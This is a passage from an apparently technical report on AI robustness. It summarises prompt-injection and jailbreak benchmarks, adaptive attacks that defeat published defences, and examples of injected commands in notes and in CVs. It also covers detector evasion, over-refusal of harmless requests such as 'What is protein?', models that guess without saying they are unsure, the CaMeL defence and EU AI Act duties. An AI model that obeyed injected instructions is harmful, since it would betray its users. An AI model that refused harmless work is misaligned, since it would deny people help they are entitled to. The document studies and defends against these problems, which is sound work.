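For a given average, the rate at many attempts is highest when all targets are equally vulnerable. Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports, show how far a real model can be from that case:

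| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The success rate over ten attempts was almost as high as it would be if attempts were independent, but the rate over a hundred was much lower than independence would predict, so some targets were probably much harder than others. Nobody could have calculated the 63% from the single-attempt rate. A robustness requirement should state the number of attempts, and testers should run all of them.

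Which success rate to measure depends on the attacker. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can keep trying until the developer blocks the account. Someone who plants instructions on a popular web page may get only one attempt at each agent that visits, so the single-attempt rate is the one that matters. Many agents may visit, and if a million do and the attack works on 0.2% of them, it hijacks about 2,000.

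### Published defences under adaptive attack

Many defences for image classifiers passed weak tests and then failed against attacks designed for them, and researchers have repeated this weak testing with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, some retrain the model, and some add a separate filter for injected instructions.

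The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using four general methods:

- gradient descent, as in the attacks on image classifiers
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker model on the results of its own attempts
- random search, which makes many small changes and keeps the most successful
- people, who study the defence and write attacks by hand

The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

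The original tests and the retests measured different things. A near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks may be accurate for that list, but it predicts little about how the defence will perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Developers have to assume that such attackers will appear once a product is popular enough to be worth attacking. Even if a determined expert can break a defence, it can still stop casual attackers and make attacks take more time and resources. A developer who claims this benefit should report how many attempts or how much computing power an adaptive attack needs.

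### Public red-teaming competitions

Public competitions to break AI systems for prizes or recognition bring in many adaptive attackers at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes one that tested 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and entrants had to hijack them without the user noticing. NIST's AI centre worked on the study with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

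The 464 entrants made 272,000 attack attempts, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5% in the competition is about a ninth of its single-attempt rate in the Gray Swan benchmark above. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of attacks, because the competition counts every failed idea that entrants tried, whereas the benchmark uses attacks that The Decoder calls "very strong". The competition rate also depends on when entrants stop. If they stop after a success but persist after a failure, models that are harder to attack will collect more failed attempts and look even more robust.

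An earlier and larger competition compared direct attacks, made by the user, with indirect attacks, made through outside material that the agent reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models, with more than 62,000 successes. The average success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. For actions that the agent's rules prohibited, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The agents resisted direct attacks much better than indirect ones, although the scenarios also differed.

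Success rates with different denominators can easily mislead. The same study reports 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which works out to about 3.4%, but it gives an overall success rate of 12.7%. The two figures must count or weight the attempts differently, so neither can be compared with the 3.2% from the later competition without recalculating them on the same basis.

The researchers also replayed a selected set of attacks from the competition. With ten queries, the success rate approached 100% for most models, including two that entrants had never attacked, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. Attacks therefore transfer between language models, as they do between image classifiers.

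The researchers He and Zharmagambetov published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a family of open models, but on no closed model. This is weak evidence that attacks no longer transfer from open models to closed ones, because the researchers may have chosen those 95 because they failed on closed models. The organisers plan new competitions every quarter, since developers will learn to block the old attacks.

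### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

A jailbreak can take several messages, but many benchmarks allow only one. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total across the models. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could respond to refusals, take on a role or escalate gradually.

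Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9%, and multi-turn rates from 7.9% to 88.3%. The two tests ranked the models differently:

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
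| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Single-turn attacks, which use only one prompt, succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn success rate but the fourth-highest single-turn rate. Turning on reasoning, which makes a model work through a problem before it answers, halved the multi-turn rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

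The Nova results are odd because extra turns should not make an attacker less successful. An attacker with several turns can always begin with the best single prompt. The most likely explanation is that the two tests contained different requests. The single prompts included profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn attacks included murder and bomb threats. A model that often allows profanity but usually refuses violent requests could produce this pattern. The gap between a model's two scores therefore does not measure the effect of extra turns alone, and Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal.

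Small differences in the multi-turn ranking mean little. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks. If these attacks were independent, a rate of 12% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But they came from only about 97 conversations per model, and attacks in the same conversation are probably related, so the margin could be closer to six points. The order of the seven models with rates between 11% and 16% is therefore uncertain.

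Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when buyers conclude that models need extra protection. Conley and Chang say they picked difficult prompts and tested models without the filters and instructions a finished product would have. Both choices raise the rates, so their figures are not estimates of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The reversals in rank are more useful, because a general bias towards high rates would not explain them.

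### Prompt injection in the developers' reports

Developers publish their own prompt-injection results but use different tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds Anthropic's comparison with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the table, a dash marks a condition that is unclear from these accounts.

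| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | — | Off | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | — | On | 0% |
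| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | — | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | — | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | — | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding task but usually failed when it operated a computer and the attacker had 200 attempts. The coding result is therefore not useful to a company that wants an agent to fill in web forms.

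Two safeguards made a large difference for Claude Opus 5. One scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. With both on, no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be about 2.3% by the 3/n rule, and an attacker who studied the safeguards might succeed more often.

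The clearest comparison between companies is Claude Opus 5's 2.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0%, because both models were tested with the same attacks and number of attempts. OpenAI also used one attack set to compare GPT-5.6 Sol (27.0%) with GPT-6 Astra (8.5%), but it specifies safeguards only for GPT-6 Astra, so some of the drop may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

Comparing Claude Opus 5's 2.0% with GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is less reliable because the rates come from different attack sets, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate differs by seven points between them. If the larger set raises every model's rate by the same proportion, GPT-6 Astra's rate on the smaller set would be about 6% (8.5 × 20/27). That would still be about three times Claude Opus 5's rate, but attack sets rarely affect all models equally.

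OpenAI's internal test gives much lower rates. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra's failure rate at 0.21%. These are averages per query rather than rates over 15 attempts. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so the test mainly shows resistance to a familiar attacker. It can track progress across OpenAI models, but its figures are not comparable with Anthropic's.

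Google publishes a model card and a separate safety framework report for its Gemini 3 models, according to VentureBeat. Outside tests cover some of Google's models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 8.5% of human entrants' attempts succeeded in the competition. That per-attempt rate isn't comparable to GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%, which was measured over 15 attempts. A buyer choosing between current models from all three companies would need to run the same test on all of them.

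Even the Gray Swan comparisons use fixed attacks that people wrote against earlier models, so they rank models by resistance to known attacks. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that attacks will succeed more often once attackers adapt.

Jailbreak resistance can get worse between versions, which is another reason to retest after an update. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it changed both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw jailbreak resistance decline.

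### Refusals of harmless requests

A developer can lower the attack success rate by making a model refuse more requests, but some of those requests will be harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives an example from the week Claude Fable 5 came out. The question "What is protein?" triggered a safety filter, which sent the question to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5 later answered it normally.

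The harmless requests a filter blocks can easily outnumber the attacks it stops, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. It blocks 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks are mistakes. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while catching the same number of attacks would remove about 9,000 of those mistakes.

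Developers sometimes make a model handle harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer legitimate ones, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra compared with its predecessors. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Claude Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, so the figure needs to be paired with a security test. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

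In other cases there is a trade-off. Anthropic reports that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the users. A security team testing its own company's network sends many requests that look like attacks, so it may find the older model more useful.

A requirement for an agent should therefore limit both kinds of error. For example, a buyer could require that attackers who know the safeguards fail in all 300 independent test scenarios, with 15 attempts at each. By the 3/n rule, this would show that similar attackers succeed in fewer than 1% of scenarios of that kind. The buyer could also require that, with the same safeguards on, the agent complete at least 95% of a set of ordinary tasks and refuse no more than one harmless request in 1,000.

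## Detecting unsuitable conditions and falling back safely

No system is robust to everything, so a reliable one must detect when it is outside its intended domain and limit the harm when it fails. If the town's shuttle encounters fog thicker than its contract covers, it can pull over and call an operator. The passengers will be late, but that is much less harmful than hitting a pedestrian.

Such a design needs a score for how unusual each input is, a threshold for that score, a rule for when to abstain or hand over, a fallback, and monitoring that shows when any of these has stopped working.

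### Scoring how unusual an input is

Most detectors add a score to an already trained classifier. The simplest score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any label. A low value suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Other scores measure how far the input's features, the numbers the network computes just before its final layer, are from those of the training images.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither kind of score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that no label clearly fits best, which also happens with ambiguous but ordinary pictures. Distance fails when the network has never learned the features that would distinguish a new input from familiar ones. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A common distance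 score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training task did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the best detector of out-of-distribution inputs depends on the network's design, its training and the severity of the distribution shift. Developers should therefore choose a detector after training the model, and test it again after retraining.

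### Setting the threshold

Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, then count how many unfamiliar inputs also pass. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 22 detectors this way on pictures from a prototype machine for sorting food and other small objects. It also tested them with the threshold set so that 99% of normal inputs pass, because a factory usually cannot afford to throw away 5% of its good products. The table gives the share of unfamiliar items that passed, averaged over four sorting tasks and two network designs.

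| Unfamiliar items | Best detector, 95% of good items pass | Best detector, 99% pass | Highest-probability score, 99% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 36% | 55% | 88% |
| Non-food objects, such as glass and stones | 20% | 37% | 83% |
| Unrelated photographs | 0% | 0% | 76% |

In a batch of 10,000 items that included ten stones, the best detector would reject about 500 good items and catch eight of the stones at the 95% setting. At 99%, it would reject only about 100 good items but catch six stones. It missed some kinds of object much more often than average. On the almond task, at the 95% setting, it let through 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts.

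The choice of test images can change the result even more. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 of ImageNet's own test images that show something outside its 1,000 categories, such as an aquarium fish mislabelled as an electric ray. When set to accept 95% of normal images, a leading classifier with its best detector also accepted 65% of these images, compared with 17% on an earlier curated test and 1% on pictures of plants. Every practical combination of model and detector accepted at least 51%.

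These photographs had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they are close to a worst case, but they still show that a detection rate means little without a description of the test images. When the researchers gave one model the correct names of all the unfamiliar objects, it let through only 6%, so the difficulty was in listing beforehand which objects might appear.

### Coverage and selective error

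A system that abstains needs two performance figures. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its answer would be wrong and 0 otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use these definitions:

coverage = average of g(x)

selective error = average of [ℓ(x) × g(x)] / coverage

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective error is the error rate among those answers. A requirement has to limit both. According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), a designer can either set a maximum error and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise error.

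Geifman and El-Yaniv use a labelled sample to set the confidence threshold so that selective error stays below a target with a stated probability. Their CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 6.5% of all images. With a target of 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those. The guarantee holds only if later cases come from the same distribution as the sample.

To see why that condition matters, suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and abstains on the 1,000 it is least confident about. The hospital then buys a new scanner, and the model's overall error rate doubles.

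| | Familiar scanner | New scanner, confidence uninformative | New scanner, confidence misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors if the model answers everything | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Errors among the 1,000 least confident | 550 | 200 | 100 |
| Errors among the other 9,000 | 450 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Selective error | 5.0% | 20.0% | 21.1% |

On the familiar scanner, abstaining on 10% of scans halves the error rate on the rest. This works only because the model would have been wrong on 55% of the scans it abstained on, 5.5 times its average error rate. If confidence no longer predicts errors, abstaining doesn't reduce the error rate. If the model is most confident where it is wrong, abstaining raises the error rate on the scans it answers.

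In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. The adjusted confidence was accurate on ordinary images but became much less accurate as the images grew more corrupted. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best under heavy corruption, though their confidence also became less accurate as corruption increased. Five networks gave most of the benefit.

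Newer models have the same weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders (pre-trained networks that turn pictures into features) on aerial and satellite images with simulated cloud and other damage. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the models were so confident that they abstained on almost no images. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles solved the problem. Another method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that abstention also became less effective at isolating easy cases when tumour slides came from a new hospital.

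Abstention is therefore useful for hard cases in familiar conditions, but it is weak protection against unfamiliar conditions. Where possible, designers should check the conditions directly. For example, a hospital's software can read the scanner's model number from the image file and reject images from any scanner that nobody has validated, however confident the classifier is.

### Language models that decline to answer

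Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder for language models because nobody can say exactly which inputs are familiar. *AP-OOD* (2026) attributes this to the breadth of their training data, which developers often keep private, and to training in several phases. Research has instead focused on whether a model indicates when it cannot answer.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) asks models questions that have no answer or that they cannot answer directly. Saying "I don't know" or pointing out a problem with the question counts as abstaining. The paper found that models trained to reason at length did badly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models often have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but do not say so in their answers.

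Models guess when they don't know the answer partly because of how they are usually trained. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives abstention a reward c between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering, so it should abstain whenever p is below c.

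In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward could produce a model that always abstained. Once a model almost never attempts a problem, it has almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems.

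On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems when told always to attempt an answer. When told to be careful, it gave wrong answers to only 8.9%, while its success rate fell by just 3.1 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but the careful model's selective error, the share of its attempted answers that were wrong, was still at least a third. Its success rate was at most 20.9% before the change and so at most 17.8% after it, which means it answered at most about 27% of the problems. Some of the errors come from the training objective, which encourages attempts even on problems the model rarely solves.

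The habit partly carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the careful setting scored 0.677 on a measure that combines missed and needless abstentions, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of similar size. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, where stopping halfway can itself cause harm.

### Fallbacks and redundancy

A fallback can be a refusal, a simpler program, a safe stop or a handover to a person. AESIA recommends that a system alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if they do not respond within a safe time. Alerting people first suits a program that ranks employees for promotion, but a shuttle approaching an obstacle should stop before it alerts anyone.

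Stopping is not always safe either, as when Waymo's cars blocked intersections during the power cut. The fallback therefore needs its own robustness claim, stating how quickly the system must reach a safe state, how long it can stay there, and how many systems may need help at once.

Redundancy protects only against failures that the copies of a system do not share. AESIA gives the example of a system that detects false police reports and runs in several data centres, so a fire in one does not interrupt the service. But every data centre runs the same model, so if the model misjudges a report in one, it will misjudge that report in all of them.

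Using two different models helps less than one might expect. If each errs on a share p of cases and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

chance that both err = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

When p is 5%, both models are wrong on 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent, but on 2.6% if the correlation is 0.5. Models that share training data can easily have correlated errors. Two pneumonia models trained on X-rays from the same hospitals could both learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. If they give the same wrong answer, a rule that calls a doctor when they disagree will not help.

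Two channels are more likely to fail independently if they use different training data or different kinds of sensor than if they differ only in their random seed. Radar, for instance, still works in glare that blinds a camera. Testers should measure how often both channels fail on the same cases, rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

### Limits of handover to people

Handing a case to a person helps only if that person does better than the model would have done. The error rate of the whole arrangement is:

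coverage × selective error + (1 − coverage) × the person's error rate on the cases handed over

In the familiar-scanner example, if doctors misread 20% of the difficult scans, the total error rate falls to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If they are so rushed that they misread 55%, the total returns to 10%, and the hospital has paid for the extra work without any benefit.

The workload grows quickly, since 1,000 scans at three minutes each take 50 hours to read. A lower threshold would leave fewer scans to read but more errors among those the model answers. People who get frequent false alarms also learn to expect that nothing is wrong. Most of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in Michigan were false, so a nurse who dismissed one without looking would usually have been right.

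The main constraint in driving is time. In conditions where the cameras' range is too short to give the driver a usable warning, the designer has to either give the car a way to stop by itself or exclude those conditions from the intended domain.

A handover requirement should therefore limit the number of alarms per person per hour and set a minimum time that people are given to respond. The test should use people who have been doing the job for hours, because volunteers who know that an alarm is coming will respond faster.

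### Monitoring for drift

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date. AESIA distinguishes data drift (covariate shift over time) from model drift (concept shift over time). An operator can detect data drift without knowing the right answers, for example by tracking how often the system abstains. If the system normally abstains on 10% of 1,000 cases a week, chance alone will rarely move that rate by more than two percentage points, so a rise to 16% needs an explanation.

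A steady abstention rate is weak evidence that a system is working properly. Lehmann and colleagues' models hardly abstained under heavy cloud, and model drift may leave the inputs unchanged. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data do not fully solve this problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten of these methods on 29 shifted datasets and found that they worked for some shifts, such as artificial corruptions, but not for the full range of real ones.

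Operators therefore need correct answers for some cases, including ones the system handled alone. People tend to check only the cases handed to them, so confident errors go undiscovered. Suppose a hospital has doctors recheck 200 randomly chosen scans a month that the model handled alone, and investigates if the model got more than 16 wrong. If the error rate is still 5%, this will cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate has doubled to 10%, the check has about an 80% chance of detecting the change in the first month.

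Periodic retests complement this routine check. ISO's draft requires a re-evaluation to repeat the original validation and record how the network and its domain have changed. Retests should also cover the detector and the fallback, because a new camera can change the unusualness scores even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

### Attacks on detectors

A detector is also a function of the input, so an attacker can search for an input that fools the model and the detector together. If s is a score that is high for normal inputs and t is the threshold, the attacker's problem becomes:

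maximise L(x + δ, y) over allowed changes δ, subject to s(x + δ) ≥ t

This is the earlier attack on a classifier with one more condition, which can make the search harder but rarely makes it impossible. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors this way. A filter for prompt injection has the same weakness. An injected instruction may also be an ordinary, polite sentence that no measure of unusualness would flag.

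An attacker can also trigger the detector on purpose. If a printed pattern makes a shuttle stop, anyone who prints it could use it to block a street. Testers should therefore try both to evade the detector and to trigger it falsely, and measure how much harm an attacker can do by forcing the fallback.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

For agents, designers can restrict what untrusted text is able to cause, whether or not it fools a model. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the report he requested, and says that his address and the report's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

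1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, which opens the notes, extracts the address and the file name, fetches the file and sends it.
2. A separate model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and returns the address and the file name.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
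4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. If the call would break the policy, it blocks the call or asks the user.

If someone has hidden "delete all files" in the notes, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the notes cannot add one. The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with another. That might fool the model, but a policy that allows the report to be sent only to people who already have access to it would block the email.

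The security property is that untrusted text cannot change the program, and values from untrusted sources can reach a tool only where the policy allows. This holds even if the attacker completely controls the reading model's output, so a better-worded injection does not help. It depends on the interpreter having no relevant bugs and on the policies being sound. Even when the property holds, a web page can make the reading model return a false summary, which the agent passes on to the user.

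CaMeL's guarantee makes the agent less flexible. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The gap would be larger for requests such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the planner has to write the program before the email is read. Policies that often ask the user for approval also share a weakness of human handover, since people who approve twenty harmless actions may not read the next one.

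*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes simpler designs based on the same principle, that untrusted text an agent reads must not be able to trigger consequential actions. The most restrictive design lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. This would work for a customer service menu, but not for web research.

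Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Mullins and colleagues had the planner write a complete plan in advance, with branches for the screens that might appear. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Injected text could not add actions, but a misleading button could still steer the agent down the wrong branch of a valid plan.

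Lower performance is easiest to justify where tasks are predictable and mistakes are expensive, as in paying invoices. For open-ended browsing, a company may prefer an ordinary agent with filters, provided the agent has no access to private files or payments.

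## Robustness in law and technical standards

A buyer can write limits on errors, successful attacks and false alarms into a contract. European Union law will also require some AI systems to be robust. The law sets no numerical thresholds, so standards bodies and the companies that sell the systems have to define testable requirements.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. Three of its five paragraphs contain the main duties:

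- Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle.
- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after release, they must limit the risk that its biased outputs become its later inputs.
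- Paragraph 5 requires resilience to outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must cover data poisoning (tampering with training data), model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels.

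This is still well short of a robustness claim. The provider has to choose the perturbations, the metric and the acceptance criterion.

### Who must comply, and when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. AI that is a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, counts as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

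The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. It applies wherever the company is located, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Owotogbe and colleagues. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000.

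These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the standards and the national authorities were late. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses, the new dates will hold even if the standards are not ready.

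A system already on the market by its compliance date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company that sells one copy in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years. This is a poor fit for robustness because a recruitment tool with an unchanged design can lose accuracy as jobs, applicants and CV styles change, yet remain exempt.

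Article 15 does not apply to some products. Cars, trains and aircraft are on a separate list in Annex I, and their own safety laws will eventually incorporate the Act's requirements, so the town's shuttle would have to meet vehicle law. In 2026 the European Union moved machinery to the same list, and the Commission, the EU's executive, must add matching rules to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

### General-purpose models

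Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, and must give the model adequate cybersecurity protection against threats including model theft and attempts to bypass safety measures, such as jailbreaks. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as The Legal 500 notes, so these duties are already enforceable, unlike those in Article 15.

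A developer has to test whether attackers can misuse its model, but Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty for accidental causes of failure, such as distribution shift or noisy data. The developer therefore doesn't have to test whether the model gives the same answer to a reworded question.

There is a reasonable case for the omission, since a general-purpose model has no clear intended domain in which to be robust. If a company builds a recruitment tool on the model, the tool has a clear domain, and Article 15 applies to it. But the company may find a weakness that only the model's developer can correct. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply, but the company remains responsible for complying.

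### Gaps in the wording

One of Nolte and colleagues' criticisms of Article 15 is that it splits a single idea between two terms. In the AI Act, robustness concerns accidental causes and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones, whereas machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and 2020 white paper also placed resistance to attack under robustness, but the Commission separated the two in its first draft of the Act. The EU's Cybersecurity Act makes a different distinction, since its definition of a cyberthreat includes accidental events.

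Another problem is that the Act regulates systems, while most researchers test models. A system also includes sensors, databases, interfaces and filters. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. Separate tests can miss failures that arise between components, for example when the program that reads CVs jumbles a two-column page before the model scores it.

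The Act also leaves "consistent" and "lifecycle" undefined. "Lifecycle" could mean only the years of use, or everything from design to retirement. Nolte and colleagues mention measuring consistency by the variance of a metric over time, as researchers often do, but this can mislead. Suppose one tool's monthly accuracy alternates between 88% and 92% for six months, while another's falls by a point a month from 93% to 88%. The variances are 4 and about 2.9, so the second tool looks more consistent even though it is getting worse. A minimum accuracy and a limit on decline since release would be more useful.

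### Does the split between accident and attack matter?

An applicant who uses white text on a white background in a CV to instruct the model to rank them first is attacking the system, whereas a CV layout that the software misreads is an accident. An applicant who copies every phrase of the job advertisement into their CV may be gaming the system, but the employer invited the application, so it is unclear whether that applicant is an "unauthorised third party" under paragraph 5.

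The label makes little difference to testing. The same provider is responsible for all three cases, under the same article and with the same maximum fine. One test plan can cover all three, as long as its section on attacks includes an adaptive search.

The distinction between accidents and attacks matters for proving compliance. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly stricter duty for accidents, because providers have more control over them. The difference is probably small in practice, since both duties depend on the state of the art and on how much remaining risk is acceptable.

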